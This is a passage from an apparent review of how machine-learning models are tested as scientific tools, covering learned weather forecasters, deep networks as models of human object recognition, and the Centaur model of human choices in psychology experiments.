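Hakim and Masanam expected the network to fail. In the real atmosphere, a local disturbance takes time to affect distant places, but nothing in the training prevented the network from changing its forecast for the whole globe at once.

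In one test, researchers placed an area of low pressure about five kilometres above the north-west Pacific, with no wind around it. Air should start to move towards the low, and the Coriolis effect should then turn it until it flows around the low. After an hour, the network had air moving inwards at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise, and after six hours it was blowing nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. The timing is plausible, since a Foucault pendulum, which the earth's rotation also turns, takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn at that latitude. When the researchers repeated the test on the equator, where the Coriolis effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

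They also placed weak lows in the tropical Atlantic in summer. Lows less than about 5 hPa deep did not grow, while deeper ones rapidly became hurricanes. Hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour, and when Hakim and Masanam removed all the vapour from the air, a low that had previously become a hurricane died out. In the other two tests, steady heating near the equator sent waves towards higher latitudes over 20 days, and a winter disturbance over the Pacific developed into realistic storms with fronts.

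Philosophers of science call a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. These tests were fairly severe for the claim that the network had learned some dynamics, because the network could not have memorised a motionless low or a hurricane without moisture. But Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physical model and described the agreement with theory as "qualitatively, if not quantitatively" right, so a network could pass these tests and still get the strength of a response badly wrong.

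### The growth of tiny errors

Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Errors in the smallest motions grow within hours and spread to larger ones, so even near-perfect measurements would not extend forecasts much beyond two weeks. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, which goes beyond ordinary chaos, where small errors grow at a steady rate and halving them always extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

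Selz and Craig tested the learned model Pangu-Weather by starting forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty about the weather. They measured the spread between forecasts by the variance of the wind. In the physical model ICON, run at 2.5-kilometre resolution, the spread grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather it grew only 3.1-fold in three days, and was by then about 100,000 times too small. Someone who relied on Pangu-Weather would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. However, when the initial differences were as large as today's uncertainty, Pangu-Weather's spread after three days was only 1.9 times lower than ICON's.

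In a larger test, Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for six signs of the effect in six learned or partly learned models. No model showed all of them consistently. In ICON, for example, early error growth occurs where it is raining, because condensing vapour drives it, but none of the six models showed this connection. Some produced fast early growth, but only from numerical noise. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, this fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig switched from graphics processors to ordinary processors, which compute with higher precision.

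Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a tiny change, so these tests take the correct answer from theory and physical simulations. The main comparisons also started from a single date in June 2021. Still, a result that depends on the type of processor is clearly an artifact of the computation.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the missing butterfly effect and the high accuracy have the same cause. ERA5 leaves out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network trained on it can learn their average influence on larger weather systems without reproducing the errors those motions amplify. To test this, they trained networks on one of Lorenz's simplified models of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts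 of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained on only the slow variables at every tenth step.

Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Small errors grew slowly in its 24-hour network, which gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In its 1-hour network, they grew almost as fast as in ICON, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than that from the simplified atmosphere because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times as often, which gives it more chances to add its own errors. The 1-hour network also produced more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible.

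Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. Physical equations are useless for this because friction and mixing smooth out differences, so running the equations in reverse rapidly amplifies small errors. But a network trained on ERA5 could reconstruct past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. It had evidently learned atmospheric dynamics that are much easier to reverse than the real ones.

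Selz and Craig see no sign that this harms ordinary forecasts, because today's initial errors are too large for the butterfly effect to matter much. But a scientist who used the learned models to find out how far ahead weather is predictable would get the wrong answer.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Climate change is producing weather without precedent in the records, so forecasters need to know whether a network can extrapolate from weaker events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained FourCastNet without any examples in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excluded nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data and on data with the same number of examples removed at random.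 They tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa.

The versions trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though they underestimated their strength. The versions trained without strong storms predicted pressures barely below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Such a forecast would be dangerous because nothing in it indicates an error. A standard test would not have revealed the problem, since all the versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather.

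The training data still contained many deep lows outside the tropics, but these did not help, because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses and so their wind and pressure are related differently than in tropical cyclones. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the network did much better on storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, it matched the network trained on all the data. Such transfer may also explain why GraphCast, another learned model, predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, a success mentioned in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026).

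Sun and colleagues also checked a law that cyclones approximately obey above the layer of air near the ground. At distance r from the centre,

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, V the wind speed around the centre, and f the strength of the Coriolis effect. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, which must balance the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. The law holds for the Category 5 storms in ERA5. In FourCastNet's forecasts it failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even for the network trained on all the data. That network could therefore predict a storm's pressure fairly well while giving it winds that did not fit.

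More recent models may do better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two operational ones had a larger relative advantage over the IFS near cyclones than globally. But the models' training data included intense cyclones, so these results don't show that the models could forecast a storm stronger than any in that data.

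### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested extrapolation without retraining any models. They collected every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind speed in ERA5 broke the local 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from neighbouring grid cells in the same event. On all the data for 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, at most lead times. On the records, HRES beat both of these models and Pangu-Weather at nearly every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short when records were broken by larger margins, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit near the old record.

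Wessel and colleagues replied that this compares different kinds of forecast. The networks were trained to minimise average error, usually squared error, which pulls their forecasts towards the mean of the possible outcomes. If a heatwave is equally likely to reach 40 degrees or stop at 34, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 37, a temperature that won't occur. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, which may include the extreme. They therefore compared ensembles using the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if a record is set and 0 if not.

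| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Share of heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | baseline | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover the different lead times. The corrected IFS missed as few records as the learned models, but partly because it predicted too many records.

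These results depend on which dataset defines a record. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues scored the learned models in the table against the operational analyses, on which those models had been fine-tuned. Against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and the IFS predicted records better at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues then used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which favour neither kind of model as directly. The learned models again did better, by 7 to 10 per cent at a lead time of three days and by 16 to 19 per cent at three and a half days.

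In their reply, Wessel and colleagues show that learned models can forecast record heat better than the physical ensemble, at least in the one year they studied. Zhang and colleagues had thought learned ensembles would probably have the same trouble with records as single forecasts. The reply explains the earlier result less convincingly. Averaging should matter least at short lead times, when the possible outcomes are still close together, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at those lead times. The older networks may also have extrapolated poorly, and Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that newer ones do too.

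### Keeping the equations and learning the rest

A hybrid model keeps the equations researchers trust and learns replacements for the parts they trust less. NeuralGCM computes the large-scale motion of the air from standard equations and uses a network in place of the parameterizations for clouds, rain, radiation and other processes too small for the grid. Its developers trained the network while it was coupled to the equations, on forecasts of up to five days, so that the two parts would work well together.

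When Selz and Craig ran NeuralGCM on ordinary processors, it showed no sign of the rapid error growth that characterizes the butterfly effect. One might have expected the effect, since the network could learn how condensing vapour releases heat. The model's coarse grid can't be the whole explanation, because ICON showed the effect at a similar resolution. Selz and Craig think it was absent because the network learned whatever corrections to the equations gave the best score on the same kind of data that other learned models use. NeuralGCM's equations still describe the flow of air, but users cannot assume that its learned part represents clouds and rain as a parameterization is meant to.

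The statistical correction that Wessel and colleagues applied to the IFS is a simpler hybrid. If the ensemble for some place has mean m and variance s², it replaces them with

μ = a + bm + a seasonal term, and σ² = γ + δs²,

where a, b, γ and δ are constants fitted to past forecasts. The physical model stays as it was, and anyone can see what the correction does. A positive a with b close to 1, for example, means that the model is usually too cold there. It achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's overall gain over the IFS, though it did less well on extremes.

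### What the physical theory still contributes

Tests of learned models depend on physical theory, even where physical models no longer give the best forecasts. Hakim and Masanam knew from theory that the wind should turn around a low within hours, and theory gave Sun and colleagues a reason to compare a cyclone's wind with its pressure. Theory also suggests where a network can apply what it has learned. Tropical cyclones work the same way in different oceans, but winter storms work differently, even at the same central pressure.

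Theory can help researchers decide what to test, but it is a less reliable guide to which failures will occur, so they still have to run the tests. Hakim and Masanam expected a failure that did not happen. According to one earlier estimate, forecasting from data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that forecasters would search for past weather that closely matched the present, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues think it also overstated how much the smallest motions matter.

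Learned models most need an independent check when people use them to study weather that has never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used one to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would turn it towards the east coast of the United States. The real Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but the altered storm turned towards the coast as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners would want to know whether such a storm is possible, and they can't learn that from the model's past accuracy. A physical model started from the same conditions could give evidence that doesn't depend on what the network learned. Hakim and Masanam had suggested in 2023 that researchers use learned models to try out many ideas quickly and physical models to test the most promising.

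## Recognising objects: deep networks as models of human vision

Vision scientists can't check a model of object recognition against equations they already trust, as meteorologists can with a learned weather model. They have many experimental results, some partial theories and, since 2012, deep networks that have come to name the objects in photographs about as well as people do. Many researchers concluded that these networks are the best available models of human object recognition. Others replied that the networks reach the same answers in a different way, and much of the argument since then has been about which tests could show this.

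### Why researchers turned to networks

The dispute is mostly about core object recognition, the ability to tell at a glance that something is a cat, a car or an aeroplane. Psychologists had theories of this ability long before deep networks. In 1987 Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise an object from a few simple parts and their arrangement, so that a cup differs from a bucket mainly in where the handle is. His theory accounts for many experimental results, but it cannot take a photograph as input.

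In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Given five guesses for each of 50,000 new photographs, it missed the correct category 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent for the previous year's winner. By 2017, accuracy was above 95 per cent for 29 of the 38 competing teams, which matched or beat people on the same photographs.

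The layers of these networks also loosely resemble the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that begins with V1 and V2. In monkeys it ends in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, where many neurons respond to whole objects. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better its internal activity predicted the firing of neurons in monkey IT cortex. This was striking because the networks had been trained only to produce correct labels.

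Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, see what followed as an example of scientists' habit of turning a successful tool into a theory of whatever they are studying. Similarly, after statisticians developed methods of inference, some psychologists began to describe the mind as a statistician.

### How Brain-Score ranks networks

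Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. For the brain part, researchers give a network the same images that monkeys saw while electrodes recorded their neurons. They then model each neuron's response to an image x as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units,

r(x) = w₁a₁(x) + w₂a₂(x) + … + b,

where a₁(x) is the activity of the first unit, and so on. They fit the weights on some of the images and check the predictions on the rest. For the behavioural part, they compare the network's answers with those of people and monkeys. Averaging all the results gives each network a single score.

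Another common method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitted weights. Researchers make a table of how differently the network responds to the two images in each pair, make the same table for the brain, and correlate the two. The correlation is high if, for example, cats are close to dogs and far from lorries in both tables.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) how little data some of these rankings used. The Brain-Score leaderboard listed more than 200 networks, but its scores for IT cortex came from three monkeys shown two very similar sets of images. The correlation between its two V1 benchmarks was only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on the first, placing in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, placing outside the top 110.

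A weighted sum of many units is also very flexible. Even untrained networks, which cannot identify anything, often predict brain responses fairly well. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks predicted neurons' responses better when their internal activity varied along more independent dimensions, whatever their size or training. A high score may therefore mean only that the weighted sum had more independent dimensions to combine.

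### Agreement on errors

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make their mistakes on different images. To measure this, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann adapted Cohen's kappa, which psychologists and doctors use to compare two people's judgements. They called the result error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the images by chance. If they agree on 85 per cent, then κ = 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. Three-quarters of each observer's mistakes are then on images that the other got right, even though 85 per cent agreement looks like a close match. A κ of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same images.

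In 2020 Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found error consistency near zero between people and a range of networks, including CORnet-S, which had one of the highest behavioural scores on Brain-Score. A larger study in 2021 compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images coped with the distortions nearly as well as people, and two did better overall. But even the best networks were only about half as consistent with people as people were with one another. On images that kept only the edges of objects, Bowers and colleagues reported an error consistency of 0.17 between people and the ten networks at the top of Brain-Score, the same as in the example above.

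### The case for controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues argue that good predictions cannot show that a network works like human vision. They give the example of a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock though their mechanisms have almost nothing in common. The images in the usual benchmarks differ in shape, colour, texture, size and background at once, so nobody can tell which of these produced the good predictions.

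One model might recognise cats by their shape and another by their fur. In ordinary photographs, things shaped like cats have fur, so both models would label them "cat" and correctly predict what people say. A million more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish the models. But an experimenter can change the texture and keep the shape by giving the cat in a photograph the skin of an elephant. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the two models would label the altered image differently.

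Geirhos and colleagues carried out this experiment in 2019, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a different one. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and had to respond quickly to keep them from reasoning out the answer. They classified the images almost entirely by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet classified them by texture between 57.1 and 82.8 per cent of the time, depending on architecture. One network classified a cat with elephant skin as "elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

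Other experiments tested whether the arrangement of parts matters. In 1996 John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to identify a set of simple objects and then showed them altered versions. Some alterations changed how two parts were related, for example by moving a line from above its neighbour to below it. Others changed more of the picture but kept all such relations. In five experiments, people often mistook an altered version for the original when the relations were kept, but rarely when one had changed, as Biederman's theory predicts. When Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues trained networks on the same objects, the networks mistook both kinds of altered version for the original, even after explicit training on the relations.

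Marin Dujmović and colleagues tested whether a network that relies on a shortcut can still appear to match the brain. They added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph, in a position that gave away the category, and the network learned to use the patch. They then placed the patches far apart for categories that evoked very different responses in monkey IT cortex. The network's similarity to the monkeys' neurons rose to about the level of networks trained on ordinary photographs, but it fell when the patches were arranged in other ways.

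The patches are contrived, because the experimenters had to know the monkeys' responses to place them. The result therefore shows that a network can match the brain closely while using the wrong features, but not that the highest-ranking networks do. The texture experiments are better evidence that they do, because those networks had learned from ordinary photographs. CORnet-S, which its developers had described as the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", also classified objects mostly by texture.

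Srivastava, Sifar and Srinivasan (2023), in *Statistical prediction alone cannot identify good models of behavior*, think the problem extends well beyond vision. They argue that prediction and explanation are bound to diverge when researchers fit large models with weak theoretical commitments to limited samples of highly variable behaviour.

### Must a model of vision work on photographs?

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accepted many of these failures but thought Bowers and colleagues were too gloomy. They found it unsurprising that networks trained to label still photographs failed at other visual tasks without different training. One such task is to judge whether the upper of two short vertical lines is to the left or right of the lower one. People find this harder when a square surrounds the lines, but easier again when more squares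 are added on either side. Standard networks do not show this recovery. But Wichmann and colleagues pointed out that many such effects have no successful traditional model either, at least none that works from images.

They want a model to predict, to explain and to compute its answers directly from images. A model that accepts any image is easier to refute, since anyone can try it on a new one. Julesz's texton theory lacked this advantage because it did not apply directly to photographs. Bowers and colleagues object that requiring a model to work from images excludes Biederman's theory from the comparison, even though it correctly predicts results that the networks get wrong. It is reasonable to require this of a finished model, but requiring it of every theory under consideration would exclude partial theories that could help someone build one.

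Wichmann and colleagues also expected many of the failures to be temporary, and changes in the texture bias support this. By 2023 some networks, including one with 22 billion parameters, favoured shape about as much as people do. But a network could pass the test with the elephant-skinned cat and still not use shape as people do. In 2018 Nicholas Baker and colleagues tested earlier networks on silhouettes. The networks did worse when the outline was jagged, which spoils local detail, than when the parts were in the wrong places, which spoils the overall shape. People showed the opposite pattern.

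In their review, Wichmann and Geirhos called networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects. They regard networks as statistical models at best, because nobody can yet explain the networks' decisions in a way useful to scientists. They also describe several ways in which networks behave differently from people. Networks that identified 70 to 80 per cent of standard photographs in most cases scored below 20 per cent when objects were shown from slightly unusual angles, though the experimenters had searched for angles that caused errors. An attacker can also make a standard network classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile by changing each pixel by at most 1 per cent of its range. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change this small could make a person see a crocodile.

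They suggest that one could assemble a set of such images on which people do well and networks get everything wrong. Because error consistency is low, one could also assemble a set on which networks do well and people do badly. Neither set could exist if people and networks recognised objects in the same way.

Wichmann and Geirhos would like a simple model of object recognition but warn that there may not be one. They quote the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who wrote that nature "seems unaware of our intellectual need for convenience and unity". In Marr's terms, object recognition may have no clean theory. If so, a mechanistic model that predicted it well might be almost as hard to understand as a deep network.

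### Saying what explains what

Colaço, Poldrack and other philosophers and scientists argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that the question of whether networks explain vision is badly posed. They ask both sides to state what they mean by an explanation, what they want to explain, and which features of the network are supposed to correspond to features of the brain. They also ask how much of the explanation the network provides and who has to be able to understand it. Carl Craver, a co-author, proposed the mechanism criterion with David Kaplan.

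A mismatch between the number of units in a network and the number of neurons in the brain is no objection to the model, because nobody claims that the numbers match. Many researchers do claim that successive layers correspond to successive areas of the ventral stream. Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love tested this claim in 2022 by feeding recorded brain activity into a network and checking whether the network could still categorise the objects. Even with activity from early visual areas, it could do so only when they fed the activity into a late layer, which counts against the claim.

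The texture bias can be treated in the same way. It is evidence against the claim that those networks explain how people categorise objects, but they may still explain something else, such as why certain neurons respond as they do. This helps to clarify the dispute, but it also lets defenders respond to any mismatch with the brain by saying that they never meant that feature of the network to correspond to anything. The guidelines help only if researchers state which features should correspond to the brain before they run the test.

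Colaço and colleagues also distinguish understanding a network from understanding how it relates to the brain. Someone who could explain every layer of a network would still have to explain why a particular weighted sum of its units predicts a particular neuron, so Sullivan's link uncertainty would remain.

### Images that make models disagree

The experimenters who repainted cats already suspected that texture was important. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) avoided the need for such a guess by generating images that two models classify differently. A person cannot agree with both models, so at least one of them must be wrong about what people see.

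Suppose that the models recognise handwritten digits, and the experimenters want an image that model A takes for a 7 and model B takes for a 3. They score each candidate image by

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that the image contains a 7 according to model A. If A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.90 for a 3 and 0.20 for a 7, the score is 0.80. Because the formula takes the smallest of the four numbers, the score is high only if both models are confident and they disagree. A computer starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial if it reached 0.75.

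The first experiment compared nine models of digit recognition. Thirty people viewed 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of models, plus 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely it was that each image contained each digit. The second experiment compared seven models that sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and horses. It used 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones, and the experimenters ran it twice, with new controversial images and 30 new people each time.

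Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to assign labels to images. When the experimenters made images that two such models would label differently, the images usually looked meaningless to people, even though each model confidently detected an object or digit. The best models in both experiments were at least partly generative, meaning they had also learned what images are like. For example, the best digit model has a separate network for each digit and chooses the digit whose network best accounts for the image.

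The model that did best on photographs had the same architecture as one of the discriminative networks, which did significantly worse. Its advantage must therefore come from its generative training or from the 20 steps in which it refines its representation of the image before producing its output. But generative training is not enough on its own, since a crude generative model that compares pixels came second on digits and last on photographs.

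None of the models predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of other people did. The winning models also did worse than some of the others on the ordinary images. On ordinary photographs, the model that best predicted people's answers was a standard discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet, so a researcher who tested only on those photographs would have chosen a different model. Golan and colleagues note that the true model should have won on both kinds of image.

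### Images that only a network recognises

To recognise a cat in any light, a system has to ignore differences in lighting. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether networks ignore the same differences as people do. They took a natural image x, recorded the activity f(x) at one stage of a network, and then adjusted an image of random noise, x′, until

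f(x′) ≈ f(x).

They called x′ a model metamer, by analogy with the metamers that researchers had made to study texture. Each stage of the network receives input only from earlier stages, so once the activity matches at one stage, it also matches at all later ones. The network therefore gives both images the same label. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognise x′ too.

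The first test used five networks that ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. People assigned each image to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. They could recognise metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell at later stages and was near chance at the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, although the networks recognised them as reliably as the original photographs. Five networks trained on larger sets of images gave similar results, as did networks trained without labels. Metamers from the late stages of two speech-recognition networks sounded like noise.

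Texture bias was not why the metamers were hard to recognise. Training on repainted pictures makes a network rely more on shape, but it did not make the metamers any easier to recognise. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, did help, though metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images. The benefit did not clearly come from making the networks harder to fool, since among 25 networks trained this way, those that were harder to fool did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31).

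Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that its task does not require it to ignore. If the task caused a network to ignore these differences, other networks trained on the same task should recognise its metamers.

The objection that nobody encounters metamers outside a laboratory is reasonable if the network is meant to predict how people respond to photographs. It is weaker if the network is supposed to work like human vision, because a network that ignored only what people ignore would have produced metamers that people could recognise. Some changes to the networks made their metamers more recognisable without improving predictions of brain activity, so researchers who relied on brain benchmarks alone could have missed the improvement.

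### Larger networks and models of the whole brain

The networks in these experiments are now several years old, and newer ones may not fail in the same ways. Whether more capable networks are better models of vision seems to depend on the measure. In 2014, more accurate networks also predicted IT neurons better. By 2023, larger training sets had made networks more robust to distortion, and newer networks made errors somewhat more like people's. But larger training sets had not made late metamers recognisable. These results do not show whether today's most capable networks also predict brain activity better.

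Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, see no reason why making networks larger should make them more like brains. Engineers improve networks by adding data, parameters and computing power, while brains are the product of evolution and development. Larger networks may therefore predict better without using the brain's mechanisms.

Researchers have begun to train networks directly on brain recordings. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a network from Meta that predicts activity across the whole brain from video, sound and text. It takes its inputs from existing AI models and learned from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. The researchers trained it on about 450 hours of recordings from 25 people and tested it on 695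 others.

In the dataset with the clearest recordings, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the median person's own recording. A single person's scan is very noisy, so outperforming it is easier than it sounds. Still, the result suggests that scientists could try out a study on the model before scanning anyone.

Lin (2023), in *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, expected the dispute over Bowers's criticisms to prompt work that reconciles explanation and prediction. TRIBE v2 goes some way towards this, because d'Ascoli and colleagues also used it to repeat classic controlled experiments. They gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, each for one second, although they had trained it on films, short videos and spoken stories. It correctly predicted which areas of the brain respond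 most to each category, including the fusiform face area for faces.

This shows that the model can predict the effect of changing one factor in an unfamiliar kind of experiment, but it doesn't show how the brain recognises a face. The people in the training data had watched videos that contained faces, so the network could have learned where the brain responds to faces without detecting them from the same features the brain uses. Tests with repainted pictures or metamers would be a better way to check whether it uses those features. The model's accuracy kept rising as the researchers added recordings, with no sign of levelling off, but more recordings of the same kind would not answer this question.

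Some researchers hope such models will become digital twins, which reproduce the brain activity or behaviour of a particular person or group. Serre and Pavlick think accurate models of the brain could be very useful in medicine, for example to adjust electrical brain stimulation for people with Parkinson's disease. But even if no test could distinguish a twin's output from real activity or behaviour, the twin would have met only a standard of prediction.

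The best evidence that such a model can reflect the brain's structure comes from mice. A network trained on recordings from the mouse visual cortex predicts responses to new kinds of images and in new animals, and it captures information about the types, shapes and connections of neurons. Serre and Pavlick consider this promising but not enough to reveal how the circuits compute. They worry that scientists will replace "one black box (the brain) with another".

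They see more promise in using networks as a source of hypotheses. In some language models, researchers can turn "good" into "bad" by adding a fixed pattern of activity that stands for "opposite", and the same pattern works for other words. If human concepts are organised in a similar way, the difference between the brain's responses to a word and its opposite should be roughly the same across pairs. Neuroscientists could test this with brain recordings, and the result would be informative even if the language model differs from the brain in other respects.

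### Severe testing in 2026

Bowers and colleagues' critique used the idea of severe testing, for which the philosopher Deborah Mayo is known. Mayo wrote about their work in January 2026, in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Mayo, 2026). Under her minimal requirement, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of revealing that the claim was false. Suppose that 95 per cent of networks that use shape and 95 per cent of networks that use texture would pass a test on ordinary photographs. A pass would then provide no evidence about which feature a network uses. If only 5 per cent of the texture networks could pass a test on repainted photographs, a pass on that test would be strong evidence that a network does not use texture.

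Mayo also objects to calling these failures "negative results" and suggests "falsifying results" instead. In statistics, a null result usually means that a study failed to find an effect, which may be because the study was too small. But if a network ignores whether one part is above or below another, that is direct evidence against the claim that it recognises objects as people do.

Jeffrey Bowers replied in the comments that there had been some progress, but not much. A recent Brain-Score competition had asked researchers to design tests that make models fail. But he said journals and conferences were still much more interested in similarities between networks and people than in differences. His group had built MindSet: Vision, a collection of psychological experiments for testing networks, and leading machine-learning conferences had rejected it three times. One reviewer complained that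 the results did not make clear how to improve the models.

Bowers is describing the rejection of his own group's work, and editors may have had other reasons. Wichmann and Geirhos also point out that when one network fails a task, another with a different architecture or training may succeed, which limits what a failure can show. Bowers had met this objection when he criticised Centaur, a network that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. He answered that another model might well succeed, but the published one had not, and that researchers would struggle to build a better model if they could not publish the flaws of existing ones.

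## Predicting human choices: Centaur and the search for simple theories

Centaur, the network that Bowers had criticised, is good at predicting people's choices across many kinds of task in psychology experiments. Its critics raise much the same objections as they did to network models of vision. But researchers have also found a way to use such a network to identify the mistakes in a simple theory, which might lead from prediction to understanding.

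### One model for 160 experiments

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wanted a single model for all such tasks. They transcribed 160 published experiments into ordinary English and called the collection Psych-101. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session and gives the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, which key they pressed and what happened next.

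The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict the key each person pressed. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a set of extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

They scored each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The table gives average scores for Centaur, for Llama without the extra training, and for specialised cognitive models.

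| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its score of 0.44 means it typically gave a probability of 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments those models covered.

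But the comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit such a model to each participant separately. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameters to all participants. Centaur reads a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so it can adjust to someone who learns unusually slowly, whereas a specialised model with shared parameters can't.

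The other three tests involved distribution shifts. The new cover story was for the two-step task, in which people first choose between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet the rest of the time. There, people choose between two aliens, who may or may not give them treasure. Psych-101 included this task with spaceships, and the test replaced them with magic carpets. For the three slot machines, the specialised model used parameters fitted to a version with two machines, and it did little better than guessing, which would score ln 3, or 1.10. For the logic test, Binz and colleagues had no specialised model to compare, because nothing in the training data was similar enough to fit one.

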